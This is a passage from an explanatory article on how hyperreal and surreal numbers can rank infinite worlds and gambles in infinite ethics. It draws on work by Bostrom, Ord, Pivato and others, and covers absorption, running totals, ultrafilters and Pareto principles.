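# Hyperreal and surreal numbers as measures of infinite value

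## Why one infinity is not enough, and two number systems that have more

Hyperreal numbers and surreal numbers are two extensions of the real numbers that contain infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Abraham Robinson used the hyperreals in the 1960s to give calculus a new foundation, and John Conway came to the surreals in the 1970s from the study of games. Philosophers and economists later borrowed both to evaluate possible worlds that contain infinite good and gambles that carry an infinite prize, because ordinary arithmetic gives all of these the same value, or no value at all.

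An immortal person might enjoy two units of well-being every day in one world and one unit every day in another. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, writes these worlds as (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...). The days are "locations", his word for the parts of a world that carry value, which could also be people or regions of space. Nearly everyone would rather live in the first world, but the total well-being is infinite in both.

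The same problem arises with gambles. Suppose one coin flip gives an infinite prize on heads and nothing on tails, while another gives the same prize on heads and 10,000 units on tails. Chen and Rubio (2020) use this example in *Surreal Decisions* and hold that a rational person prefers the second flip, since it is as good on heads and better on tails.

The usual tool for infinite totals is the extended real line, which is the real numbers plus +∞ and −∞. On this line, ∞ plus any real number is ∞, and ∞ times any positive number is ∞, so both immortal lives total ∞. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The flip without a consolation therefore comes to ½·∞ + ½·0 = ∞, and the flip with one comes to ½·∞ + ½·10,000 = ∞. The two flips tie, and they would still tie if the player lost 10,000 on tails. Adding a finite amount to an infinity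 or halving it leaves it unchanged, a property called absorption.

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that absorption also undermines Pascal's Wager, the argument that one ought to wager for God because any positive chance of an infinitely good afterlife outweighs every finite consideration. Half of ∞ is still ∞, so a person who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same expected utility as a person who wagers outright. So does someone who will wager only if a lottery ticket wins, and so does someone who goes out for a beer, since they have some chance of ending up a believer. Pascal himself accepted absorption ("Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it").

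When a total includes both infinite good and infinite bad, it is undefined, because it requires calculating ∞ − ∞. The theory therefore cannot rank a gamble with a 90% chance of infinite bliss and a 10% chance of infinite misery above one with the odds reversed.

Set theory offers many infinities, including the infinite cardinal numbers. Cardinals measure the size of collections, and two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off one to one. The smallest infinite cardinal, ℵ₀, is the size of the collection 1, 2, 3, and so on. Adding one member, or even a second endless list, gives a collection that can still be paired off with the original, so ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀ and ℵ₀ + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀. There are larger cardinals, but they don't help distinguish the two immortals' totals, which are both ℵ₀.

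Bostrom calls the practical result infinitarian paralysis. If the universe holds infinitely many happy and infinitely many unhappy lives, as he thinks cosmology makes likely, then no human act changes the total of good or the total of bad. Judging acts by those totals therefore puts preventing a genocide on a par with committing one. Uncertainty about the cosmology doesn't remove the problem, because any positive probability of such a world makes the expected values of all acts equal or undefined.

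Ordinal numbers register some additions to an infinite quantity, but not all. They mark positions in a queue. After the positions 1, 2, 3, ... comes ω, and then ω + 1, which is larger. An extra unit at the end therefore makes a difference, but one at the front does not, because one item followed by an endless queue is just an endless queue, so 1 + ω = ω. (Chen and Rubio write that ordinal arithmetic lacks absorption, but this is true only when adding on the right.) A theory of value based on ordinals would treat a bonus before eternity as worthless but the same bonus after eternity as worth having. It would not even distinguish the two immortals, since the ordinal sum 2 + 2 + 2 + ... is also ω.

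Ordinals also lack negatives, because if −ω existed, adding it to both sides of 1 + ω = ω would give 1 = 0. The same argument applies to ∞ and ℵ₀. So in any system where every number can be subtracted from every other under the usual laws, infinity plus one must differ from infinity.

An ordered field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero), the usual laws of arithmetic hold, and any two numbers can be compared in size in a way consistent with these operations. The fractions and the reals are both ordered fields. The two cases above require an ordered field that also contains infinite numbers.

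### The hyperreal numbers

One way to define a real number is by a sequence of fractions that closes in on it, such as 3, 3.1, 3.14, ... for π. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) describes how to construct the hyperreals in a similar way from sequences of real numbers, but these sequences don't have to close in on anything. A real number r corresponds to the constant sequence (r, r, r, ...), while the sequence (1, 2, 3, ...), which grows without end, corresponds to the infinite hyperreal ω.

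Different sequences can name the same number, as 1/3 and 9/27 do among fractions. Two sequences name the same hyperreal if they are exactly equal at a "large" set of places. Everything now depends on which sets of places count as large, and the construction imposes these rules:

- The set of all places is large, and so is every set that leaves out only finitely many places.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
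- The places that two large sets have in common form a large set.
- Of any set of places and its complement, exactly one is large.

A choice of large sets that obeys all four rules is called a free ultrafilter. The rule about common places makes equality transitive. If a equals b on one large set of places and b equals c on another, then a equals c at least where the two sets overlap, which is also a large set. The last rule makes every pair of numbers comparable. For any a and b, the places divide into those where a is greater, those where b is greater and those where they are equal, and the rules imply that exactly one of these three sets is large. "Free" means that no finite set is large. Without that condition, every comparison could depend on a single place, such as the seventh, and the result would be the ordinary reals.

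Arithmetic goes place by place. Adding 1 to the hyperreal ω gives (2, 3, 4, ...), which is greater than (1, 2, 3, ...) at every place. Doubling it gives (2, 4, 6, ...), halving it gives (½, 1, 1½, ...), and subtracting it from itself gives zero. Its reciprocal is (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...), a positive number smaller than every positive real, or in other words an infinitesimal. (The text of Bostrom has (1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) at this point, a slip: that is the reciprocal of ω + 1.)

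Many comparisons come out the same whichever free ultrafilter one uses. For example, the hyperreal ω is always greater than 100. The sequence for ω, (1, 2, 3, ...), is greater than the sequence for 100, (100, 100, 100, ...), at every place after the hundredth. The set of those places leaves out only the first hundred, so it is large by the first rule. The same reasoning shows that ω is greater than every real number.

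The sequence (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is greater than (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) at the odd places and smaller at the even places. Both sets of places are infinite, and each leaves out infinitely many places, so the first rule does not apply. But by the last rule one of them is large. If it is the odd places, then (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) agrees with (1, 1, 1, ...) on a large set and so equals 1, while the other sequence equals 0. If it is the even places, the values are swapped. The two sequences cannot both equal ½, because their place-by-place product is (0, 0, 0, ...), and in a system with division a product is zero only when one of its factors is zero.

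So someone has to choose between the odds and the evens, and also make a choice for the primes, the multiples of three, and every irregular set of places that no formula describes. A free ultrafilter is a consistent set of all these choices. Mathematicians prove that free ultrafilters exist using the axiom of choice, the principle that one can pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. The axiom guarantees a vast number of free ultrafilters but gives no way to write one down.

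Ord notes that if the continuum hypothesis holds (the claim that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the reals), then all free ultrafilters on the whole numbers lead to hyperreal systems with the same structure. That is reassuring for a mathematician who only needs the system, but the choice of ultrafilter still affects what a particular sequence is worth. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) equals 1 under some ultrafilters and 0 under others. Whether ethics can tolerate this is disputed, and the dispute comes up again with Pivato's theorem.

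By the transfer principle, every first-order statement that is true of the reals is also true of the hyperreals. A first-order statement is a sentence of finite length about all numbers or some number, but never about all sets of numbers. Examples are "a + b = b + a", "every number except zero has a reciprocal", and "a < a + 1", which rules out absorption. None of these needs a separate proof for infinite numbers.

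Bostrom explains why the hyperreals can contain infinite numbers even though they share so much with the reals. Stating that no number is greater than all of 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1, and so on requires an infinitely long list of conditions. The statement is therefore not first-order, so it does not have to transfer from the reals to the hyperreals. This allows the hyperreals to be non-Archimedean, which means that some of them exceed every finite multiple of others.

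### The surreal numbers

Conway's construction makes numbers by a single rule, without using sequences. The rule starts with two sets of numbers already made, a left set L and a right set R, such that no member of L is greater than or equal to any member of R. Then {L | R} is a new name for a number that lies between the two sets. If several numbers would fit, it is the earliest one to have appeared.

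At first there are no numbers to put in the sets, so both must be empty. This gives the first number, { | } = 0. The next stage uses 0 to form {0 | } = 1 and { | 0} = −1. The stage after that adds {1 | } = 2 and {0 | 1} = ½, along with their negatives. Every finite stage produces only integers and fractions whose denominators are powers of two.

After all the finite stages, infinite sets of earlier numbers become available. Placing 0, 1, 2, 3, ... on the left and nothing on the right gives the surreal ω, the first infinite number to appear. Placing 0 on the left and 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, ... on the right gives the infinitesimal 1/ω. Numbers such as ⅓ and π also first appear at this stage. One stage later comes ω − 1, written {0, 1, 2, 3, ... | ω}, which is above every whole number and below ω. Later still come ω/2 and the square root of ω. Hájek prefers Conway's system to Cantor's because, starting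 from ω, Cantor's produces only larger infinities, while Conway's produces smaller ones just as easily.

The surreals contain every real and every ordinal, with the surreal ω corresponding to the ordinal ω. But surreal addition differs from ordinal addition, in which 1 + ω = ω. Conway defines the sum x + y recursively. Its left set contains every sum obtained by replacing either x or y, but not both, with a member of that number's left set. Its right set is built the same way from their right sets. For 1 + ω, where 1 = {0 | } and ω = {0, 1, 2, ... | }, replacing 1 by 0 gives 0 + ω, which is ω, and replacing ω by 0, 1, 2, ... gives 1, 2, 3, .... So 1 + ω has ω, 1, 2, 3, ... in its left set and nothing in its right set. It is greater than ω because a surreal number is greater than every member of its left set. The rule treats x and y alike, so ω + 1 is the same number.

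Negating a number swaps its two sets and negates their members, so ω − ω = 0. Multiplication has a longer recursive rule. Conway proved that the surreals form an ordered field under these operations, so absorption cannot occur. To compare two surreals, one compares each with the members of the other's sets, which appeared at earlier stages, and continues this way back to the empty set. This never requires an arbitrary choice, so the construction needs no ultrafilter.

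The hyperreal ω and the surreal ω are different objects. The first is given by the sequence (1, 2, 3, ...), and the second is the earliest number above all the whole numbers. The difference matters for measuring value because a hyperreal is made from an infinite list of reals, and the values in an infinite world also form such a list. Conway's rule does not by itself turn a list like (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into a number, which is part of the reason it never needs an ultrafilter to decide whether that list equals 0 or 1.

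### Two jobs for an infinite number

Both systems can rank the two coin flips. Suppose the prize is worth ω, read as either a hyperreal or a surreal number. The flip with nothing on tails is then worth ω/2, and the flip with the consolation is worth ω/2 + 5,000, which is greater by exactly 5,000. Chen and Rubio develop the surreal version into a full theory of gambles. The philosopher Howard Sobel, writing on Pascal's Wager, thought the hyperreal version settled the matter for decision theory: "it works and is done," as quoted by Bostrom.

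Bostrom grants much of this but separates two tasks. Decision theory takes payoffs as given. If they are hyperreal, the theorist can still multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results, without asking where the payoffs came from. They usually come from a person's preferences, which makes Pascal's conclusion easy to avoid, because someone who turns down the wager may not want heaven infinitely more than anything on earth.

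Some ethical theories take the value of a world to be the aggregate of the values of its parts. On such a theory, a world with infinitely many locations, each with a value above some fixed positive amount, and nothing bad to offset them is infinitely good, whatever anyone prefers. The theory must also assign that world a particular infinite number, and in 2011 Bostrom thought that perhaps nobody had yet tried to do this with hyperreals. The hyperreals and the surreals both contain ω, ω + 1, 2ω and ω/2, and the laws of arithmetic don't determine which infinite number is the value of a world with one unit in every location. Reading that world's list of values directly as a hyperreal gives (1, 1, 1, ...), which is the number 1, even though the world contains infinitely many units of value. Bostrom proposes using the sequence of running totals instead.

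## Adding up an infinite world with hyperreals: Bostrom and Ord

Ord gave Bostrom the idea of using running totals in 2004, and Bostrom credits him in a note to the 2011 article. Before that article appeared, Pivato (2008) used the same method in *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* to compare infinite streams of utility, with one number for each generation. Ord's 2025 paper extends the method to gambles and to value spread through space.

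Economists usually keep the total value of such streams finite by discounting, which means multiplying each later generation's utility by a smaller factor. The choice of discount rate matters a lot. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, reports that at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, a dollar invested today must return about 16 dollars in 200 years to be worth investing, while at 2.7% it must return about 206 dollars. Pivato doesn't discount, but still gives every stream a hyperreal value, even one that grows exponentially. His ranking also avoids both a "dictatorship of the present", where some finite opening stretch always settles which of two streams is better, and a "dictatorship of the future", where only the distant tails count.

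### From a list of values to a total

Reading the lists of values directly as hyperreals ranks (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1, 1, ...), but Bostrom points out that it misses smaller improvements. The second day in (1, 3, 1, 1, ...) is better by two units, but the list differs from (1, 1, 1, ...) at only one place, so both worlds are worth 1. If people can affect only finitely many locations, nothing they do changes the value of the world, and the problem of paralysis returns.

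The solution is to replace each entry with the running total up to that point, so that an improvement on the second day also raises every later entry. The hyperreal ω is represented by the sequence (1, 2, 3, 4, ...). The world (1, 3, 1, 1, ...) has running totals (1, 4, 5, 6, ...), which are two more than the entries of that sequence from the second place onward, so its value is ω + 2. A world's hyperreal total is the hyperreal represented by its sequence of running totals.

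| Local values | Running totals | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | ω |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, ... | 2, 4, 6, 8, ... | 2ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, ... | 0, 1, 2, 3, ... | ω − 1 |
| 1, 3, 1, 1, ... | 1, 4, 5, 6, ... | ω + 2 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, ... | 1, 4, 9, 16, ... | ω² |
| 1 on days 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 2, ... | √ω, rounded down |

The last total is what Ord calls a lesser infinity, an infinite number smaller than every positive real multiple of ω. He applies this to a proposal by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought a finite supply of energy could support conscious life forever if it hibernated for longer and longer periods between equal stretches of activity. Life would have infinitely many years of experience, so by cardinal arithmetic the scheme is as good as living forever without hibernating. Ord puts its value on the order of log(ω), an infinitesimal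 fraction of ω.

Unlike a mere ranking of worlds, hyperreal totals can go into an expected-value calculation. In Bostrom's example, one act is certain to produce the world worth ω + 2. The alternative is a gamble that produces (1, 1, 1, ...), worth ω, with probability p, and otherwise (1, 4, 1, 1, ...), worth ω + 3. The gamble's expected value is

pω + (1 − p)(ω + 3) = ω + 3 − 3p,

which is greater than ω + 2 if and only if p is less than 1/3.

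Elsewhere Bostrom poses a harder choice to show how much a ranking leaves open, and he does not solve it. One act is certain to produce (1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 10, ...), where every third day has a bonus of four. The other produces (4, 5, 6, 7, ...) with probability p and (1, 1, 1, ...) otherwise. Running totals can settle the choice. The two growing worlds both total roughly ω²/2, and (4, 5, 6, 7, ...) is ahead by only about 5ω/3. Since (1, 1, 1, ...) totals only ω, any chance of it that isn't infinitesimal lowers the gamble's expected value by a real fraction of ω²/2, which is infinitely more than 5ω/3. So the gamble is worth taking only if p is 1 or infinitesimally less than 1.

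### Ord's infinite sums

Ord reaches the same totals by extending the ordinary finite sum so that its upper limit can be a hyperreal. If the limit is (b₁, b₂, b₃, ...), the result is the hyperreal whose first place holds the ordinary sum up to b₁, whose second place holds the sum up to b₂, and so on. He then defines a sum "to infinity" as the sum up to the hyperreal ω. Since ω is (1, 2, 3, ...), this gives

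a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ... = (a₁, a₁ + a₂, a₁ + a₂ + a₃, ...).

Hence 1 + 1 + 1 + ... = ω, 2 + 2 + 2 + ... = 2ω, and 0 + 1 + 1 + ... = ω − 1. Adding c units at one location raises the total by c, and adding c units at every location raises it by cω. Sums that converge in ordinary mathematics can differ infinitesimally from their usual values. For example, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... is 1 − 1/2^ω instead of 1, though Ord allows rounding to the nearest real number where the difference is unwanted.

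Ord concedes that he has no principled reason to stop the sum at ω. A sum up to ω/2 also passes every finite position, and it would make (1, 1, 1, ...) worth ω/2. One of his suggestions is simply to stipulate that ω is the unit of the infinite, much as people once chose a particular platinum rod to define the metre. This seems harmless for the worlds in the first four rows of the table, because an extra unit still adds one and the world of twos is still worth double the world of ones.

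Two principles from the economics of infinite streams hold for these totals. One is strong Pareto, the principle that a world is better if at least one location is better off and none is worse off. Suppose world x is at least as good as world y at every location and better at the tenth. Then the running total of x is ahead from the tenth location onward, because y never gains on x. The locations where x is ahead leave out at most the first nine, so they form a large set under any free ultrafilter, and x has the greater total.

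Finite anonymity is the principle that swapping the values of finitely many locations leaves a world equally good. If all the swaps are among the first hundred locations, the running totals are the same from the hundredth place onward, so they represent the same hyperreal. For instance, moving the good day in (1, 3, 1, 1, ...) one step later gives the running totals (1, 2, 5, 6, ...), which still represent ω + 2. Discounting violates this principle because it makes the same day worth less the later it comes.

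### Rearranging infinitely many locations

Hotel Hilbert has a room for every whole number and one guest in each room. Bostrom compares two arrangements, in which 1 stands for a happy guest and 0 for a guest whose well-being is at zero:

- 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...
- 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...

The hyperreal totals are about 2ω/3 and ω/3. Yet the guests can turn either arrangement into the other by swapping rooms. Each has infinitely many happy guests and infinitely many at zero, so we can match the happy guests one to one with the rooms marked 1, and the others with the rooms marked 0. The total then doubles or halves, even though nobody's well-being changes and nobody arrives or leaves.

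Bostrom thinks this directly conflicts with classical utilitarianism, which holds that it makes no difference where people live. He also considers accepting it as a fairly small concession, since a theory could let the arrangement of infinitely many people matter while still giving everyone equal status. In his account, the conflict arises for the hyperreal approach once someone fixes a particular ultrafilter. But it arises even before that choice, because the arrangement with more happy rooms has the greater running total from the second room onward and so ranks higher under every free ultrafilter.

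A commenter on Schmied's *A personal update on infinite ethics*, a blog post responding to Ord, objects that on this approach one might improve things by making everyone worse off and moving people around. This can happen in the hotel. Suppose every third room has a happy guest. If we move the guests until two rooms in three have happy occupants, and then take a tenth of a unit of well-being from every guest, the total rises from about ω/3 to about 2ω/3 − ω/10, although every guest has lost well-being. So Strong Pareto holds here for rooms but not for guests. It would hold for guests if each kept a fixed place in the sum whatever room they were in, but then someone has to choose the order.

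No method of evaluation can satisfy Strong Pareto and also ignore order altogether. Ord cites Lauwers's *Intertemporal objective functions* (1998) for this result, and Lauwers demonstrates it briefly in a later survey. Suppose one stream endlessly repeats 99 ones followed by a zero, and another endlessly repeats a single one followed by 99 zeros. Both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so some permutation turns one stream into the other, and a method that ignores order must rank them equally. But the first stream is better at 98 places in every hundred and worse at none, so Strong Pareto ranks it higher.

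Weakening Pareto to apply only when everyone gains does not help. Imagine a row of people, endless in both directions, each slightly better off than the neighbour on the left. If each person takes on the well-being of the neighbour on the right, everyone gains, but the new distribution is a permutation of the old one.

Ord keeps the Pareto principle. In an email that Schmied quotes, Ord says that mathematical education has trained people in the principles of Hilbert's hotel, which are useful but wrong for this purpose. He gives the example of a universe where 99% of the people on each planet are happy and 1% are miserable, and another with the proportions reversed. The people can be matched one to one, happy with happy and miserable with miserable, but it is hard to believe that this makes the two universes equally good. Schmied adds that a permutation is such a matching, so anyone who has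 stopped measuring value by cardinal numbers should not expect every permutation to preserve a total.

How convincing this is depends on what the locations are. Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, defends sensitivity to order for successive generations. An event that happens once a week differs from one that happens once a year, even if both happen infinitely often. But he thinks such frequencies are irrelevant for an unordered set of individuals. The lists 1, 2, 3, 4, ... and 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, ... contain the same people in a different order, although odd numbers make up half of the first list and a third of the second.

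Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, give a further reason to doubt that the order in which people are listed matters. Climate policies affect who will be born, so there is no natural way to match the people who would exist under one policy with those who would exist under another, and "person number 7" need not be the same person in both streams. They take this as a case for indifference to all permutations, which means giving up Strong Pareto. Ord says he cannot see how to apply his method to a set of persons without an order. That is a serious gap for a theory of the value of worlds, since many ethical views locate value in people, who have no natural order.

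### Where to start counting

Even when the locations have a natural order, the total depends on where the sum begins. Putting a neutral day in front of the stream (1, 2, 3, ...) gives (0, 1, 2, 3, ...). The running totals change from 1, 3, 6, 10, ... to 0, 1, 3, 6, ..., a loss of n at the nth place, so the delay lowers the total by ω. Ord responds to the apparent bias against the future by noting that taking one unit from every day of (1, 2, 3, ...) also gives (0, 1, 2, 3, ...), which is worse by Pareto. Since the delay and the reduction produce the same stream, they must be judged the same way.

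This answers the objection when only one of the streams is delayed. The commenter on Schmied's post gives another case, in which a neutral day is added to the start of both. The running totals of (1, −1, 2, −2, ...) are 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, ..., and those of (−1, 1, −2, 2, ...) are −1, 0, −2, 0, −3, 0, .... If the ultrafilter counts the set of odd places as large, the difference between the streams is infinite. Adding a zero to the start of each stream removes that difference, because the running totals at the odd places are then all 0 and the streams tie.

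For a world with no first location, such as one with an infinite past, Bostrom starts from the person making the decision and expands outward in all directions by equal volumes. The value inside the growing region supplies the successive places of the hyperreal. This breaks down when part of the world lies beyond any finite distance from that person. He imagines the decision-maker living in an endless stretch of ones, after which comes a separate segment with the values

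..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, ....

Expanding from the location with value −1 gives the sums −1, then −2 − 1 + 0 = −3, then −5, and so on, which represent the hyperreal −2ω + 1. Expanding from the location with value 1 gives 1, 3, 5, and so on, or 2ω − 1, and expanding from the location with value 0 gives 0. The same segment is therefore infinitely bad, infinitely good or neutral depending on where we start, and there is no more reason to start at one location than at another.

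Centring the sum on the decision-maker avoids this only within that person's own segment. It also means that two people at different points on a line with those values would disagree about whether the world they share is good. Schmied calls it "unprincipled" to make the total depend on the observer.

Ord faces the same difficulty in three-dimensional space. He integrates value over a cube or a sphere that grows from a fixed origin. If value has the same density ρ everywhere, the cube gives 8ρω³ and the sphere gives (4/3)πρω³. Dividing each result by the volume of its shape at unit radius gives ρω³ in both cases. He admits that the procedure needs a privileged origin, which physical space is widely thought to lack, and that relativity adds further complications. He considers the problem less pressing for time.

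### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

In the St Petersburg gamble, the payout is 2ⁿ units of utility with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. (Ord's text misprints the payout as n, which would give a finite expected value of 2.) Every possible payout is finite, but each outcome contributes 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value, so the ordinary sum diverges.

Taking the outcomes one after another gives 1 + 1 + 1 + ... = ω. Ord instead goes through the utility levels 1, 2, 3, 4, ... and adds what each contributes. Only the levels 2, 4, 8, ... contribute anything, so the sum is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + .... The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, ..., and the value is log₂ ω rounded down, written ⌊log₂ ω⌋. This value is infinite, but ω is infinitely many times greater. The two calculations are for the same gamble and differ only in how the terms are grouped.

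Ord prefers to sum by utility level, but acknowledges that this method handles doubled stakes poorly. If every payout doubles, the contributions are twice as large but arrive at levels 4, 8, 16, ..., so the total is 2⌊log₂ ω⌋ − 2, two units short of double. He suggests integrating over probability instead, from the worst outcomes to the best, which would make doubled payouts worth exactly double.

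Whichever grouping one adopts, the gamble is worth more than any prize it can give. Someone with a guaranteed outcome worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋ should be willing to exchange it for a ticket, knowing that the prize will be finite and that they will regret the exchange. Giving the ticket a finite value is no better, because some version of the gamble that stops after k tosses, and so has an expected value of k, would then be worth more than the full gamble, even though the full gamble is better.

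Ord considers preventing the exchange by reserving the lesser infinities for gambles, so that no guaranteed outcome could be worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋. But sparse streams, like the one with a good day on every square number, are guaranteed outcomes with lesser infinite values. His best guess is that we have to give up the principle that a gamble is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes, which he considers a drawback.

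Hyperreal totals also don't solve the problem of fanaticism, in which any real chance of an infinite good, however small, outweighs every finite good. Ord suspects that the remedy is to limit what morality can demand of people. Bostrom had already objected that such remedies limit how much effort people owe, whereas fanaticism concerns where that effort goes.

### Two worlds with a claim to ω²

Ord finds that sums over time and sums over space, which should be consistent, can conflict. The stream (1, 3, 5, ...) has the total ω². Now consider a world that contains ω units of value at every time. Ord's definition adds up only real numbers, so it doesn't apply directly to this world, but the obvious extension is to multiply ω by ω, which also gives ω². Yet this world is better than the stream at every time, since every entry in the stream is finite.

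Ord says that a fully satisfactory theory would have to resolve this, and sketches a way to do so by summing over space and time together. Suppose the ω units at each time are spread over an infinite row of places, with one unit at each. The first n places over the first n times then contain n² units. If the other world has its 1, 3, 5, ... at a single place and nothing elsewhere, the same square of space and time contains 1 + 3 + 5 + ... up to n terms, which is also n². Both worlds are worth ω², and Ord sees a natural sense in which they should be. The tie is consistent with Strong Pareto if the locations are points of space and time, since each world is better than the other at infinitely many of them, but not if the locations are times.

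## Pivato's theorem and the arbitrary choice of ultrafilter

Bostrom and Ord's hyperreal totals require a number for the value at each location and an order in which to add those numbers. In *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, Pivato (2011) starts from preferences and works out which numbers could describe them, without assuming either the numbers or an order.

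In his framework, an option assigns an outcome to each of infinitely many locations. The locations can be times, people, or states of nature, which are the ways an uncertain matter might turn out. When they are states of nature, the option is a gamble. Outcomes need not be numbers, and one of them can be nonexistence, which allows for populations of different sizes.

### Building utilities from bundles

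Pivato first considers only pairs of options that differ at finitely many locations, and assumes that the preferences rank all such pairs. He then imposes two conditions, finite anonymity and separability. Separability means that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on what happens at the locations where they agree. For example, if two policies differ only in what happens to Ann and Ben, the ranking can't depend on how well off everyone else is.

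Preferences meet both conditions exactly when there is a utility function u such that

x is at least as good as y if and only if the sum of u(xᵢ) − u(yᵢ) over all locations i is at least zero.

Only finitely many terms differ from zero, so this is an ordinary finite sum. The values of u lie in an ordered group, a number system in which one can add, subtract and compare but not necessarily multiply. The published version, Pivato (2014), stresses that this theorem needs no Archimedean or continuity condition, unlike almost all earlier theorems of this kind.

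The proof builds u from bundles, using an arbitrary outcome o as a baseline with u(o) = 0. The bundle 3x stands for an option with outcome x at three locations and o everywhere else, and by finite anonymity it doesn't matter which three. If the bundles 3x and 2y are equally good, then u must satisfy 3u(x) = 2u(y).

Pivato then forms differences between bundles, such as 3x − 2y. A difference is positive if the first bundle is better, and zero if the two are equally good. Separability lets items common to both bundles cancel, so comparing 4x with 2y + x gives the same answer as comparing 3x with 2y. It also makes the sum of two positive differences positive, because we can place the bundles at separate locations, which never run out, and make the two replacements one after the other. If we treat all differences of zero as the same number, the differences form an ordered group, and u(x) is the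 element corresponding to a single x.

Any other utility function for the same preferences can be obtained from this one by applying a map that preserves sums and order into another ordered group, then adding a constant. So for finite differences, the preferences determine the utilities up to these changes.

The theorem covers some rules that hardly look additive, such as leximin, which ranks distributions by their worst-off person, then by the next worst-off, and so on. Leximin can be represented by a function u that turns each level of well-being into a list with −1 at that level and 0 at every other, where lists are compared at the lowest level at which they differ. Each entry in the sum of these lists is minus the number of people at that level. One person at level 1 and another at level 5 rank below two people at level 2, because only the first pair has anyone at level 1.

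By a theorem of Hahn, which Pivato cites, every ordered group can be represented by lists of real numbers compared in this way, though the lists may be infinite. For finite bundles, Pivato proves something close to the claim that every reasonable method of aggregation is a sum in some rich enough number system. Hahn's theorem doesn't extend this claim to infinite bundles, because it applies to values one already has and doesn't determine what an infinite list of them adds up to.

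The two conditions also exclude some views. Separability rules out measures of inequality that weight people by their rank in the distribution. When the locations are states of nature, finite anonymity means treating all states as equally likely, whereas Savage's decision theory derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences.

### Infinitely many differences

If two options differ at infinitely many locations, the sum of differences may not exist. Ord would compare totals over the first n locations, while Pivato compares totals over every finite set of locations. For each finite set F, he adds up u(xᵢ) and u(yᵢ) over the locations in F. He counts x as at least as good as y if x's total is at least as great as y's for a large collection of these sets. A free ultrafilter again defines what is large, but it applies to collections of finite sets instead of sets of places in a sequence.

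Pivato requires that, for any finite group of locations, the finite sets that include the whole group form a large collection. Otherwise the sets that omit Ann might form a large collection, and a benefit to her would not count.

This construction does not require an ordering of the population, because a population has the same finite subsets however its members are listed. It therefore works for a set of persons, to which Ord could not see how to apply his method. Some infinite rearrangements of the outcomes still change the total, as Strong Pareto requires.

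Pivato's proof that preferences take this form needs a third condition, a kind of continuity. Given a finite set F, let one hybrid option have x's outcomes inside F and another have y's, and let both have the same outcomes outside F, whatever those are. If the hybrid with x's outcomes is at least as good as the other for a large collection of sets F, then x must be at least as good as y, and the same must hold with "better" in place of "at least as good". Preferences satisfy separability, finite anonymity and this condition exactly when they rank options by Pivato's infinite sums.

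The word "large" in the continuity condition is defined by the ultrafilter, so choosing a different ultrafilter changes both the axiom and the ranking. The theorem derives the utilities from preferences about finite differences, but it has to assume the ultrafilter because those preferences don't favour one ultrafilter over another.

### What the choice can change

Bostrom compares a world of zeros with the world (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, ...), whose running totals are 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, and so on. The total is 1 at positions 1, 4, 7, and so on; −1 at positions 2, 5, 8, and so on; and 0 at positions 3, 6, 9, and so on. An ultrafilter contains exactly one of these three sets of positions. The second world is better than the world of zeros if the ultrafilter contains the first set, worse if it contains the second, and equally good if it contains the third.

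The gap can also be infinite. Ord's example is the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, and so on. The sum equals ω/2 + ½ if the set of odd places is large and −ω/2 if the set of even places is large.

The continuum hypothesis guarantees that the hyperreal systems share the same structure, but a world's value can still differ between them. We can pair the numbers of one system with those of another so that sums, products and order all match, and any such pairing must match 1 with 1. If Bostrom's world is worth 1 in the first system and −1 in the second, no such pairing matches the world's two values.

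The objection that ultrafilters are dictatorial does not apply to Pivato's theorem. In voting theory, an ultrafilter can represent the coalitions whose members get their way whenever they agree, and Kirman and Sondermann called a free ultrafilter of this kind an "invisible dictator". Pivato follows Fleurbaey and Michel in replying that the large collections in his theorem are collections of finite sets to sum over, not coalitions that overrule everyone else.

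### Four ways to respond

Ord's most cautious option is to call a total undefined if it depends on the ultrafilter. This is too cautious, because it discards comparisons that hold under every free ultrafilter. For example, let S be 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., and let S′ be the same sum with 7 added to one term. S′ is greater than S by exactly 7 under every free ultrafilter, but if both totals are undefined, we can't rank S′ above S.

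At the other extreme, one can adopt a particular ultrafilter. Every stream then has a value, and any two streams can be compared. But no finite description specifies a free ultrafilter, so nobody could find out whether S is good or bad.

Bostrom mentions the possibility of adding constraints until only one ultrafilter is left. For example, he supposes that someone selects an ultrafilter that matches the ranking by value density (the average value per unit of time or space) wherever densities can be compared. No ultrafilter can match all of these comparisons, because some are ties. Bostrom's world has density zero whether or not its first day improves by one unit, but every free ultrafilter ranks the improved version higher. Requiring a match only where one density is greater doesn't narrow the choice, because the stream with the greater density eventually has the greater running total and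 every free ultrafilter therefore ranks it higher.

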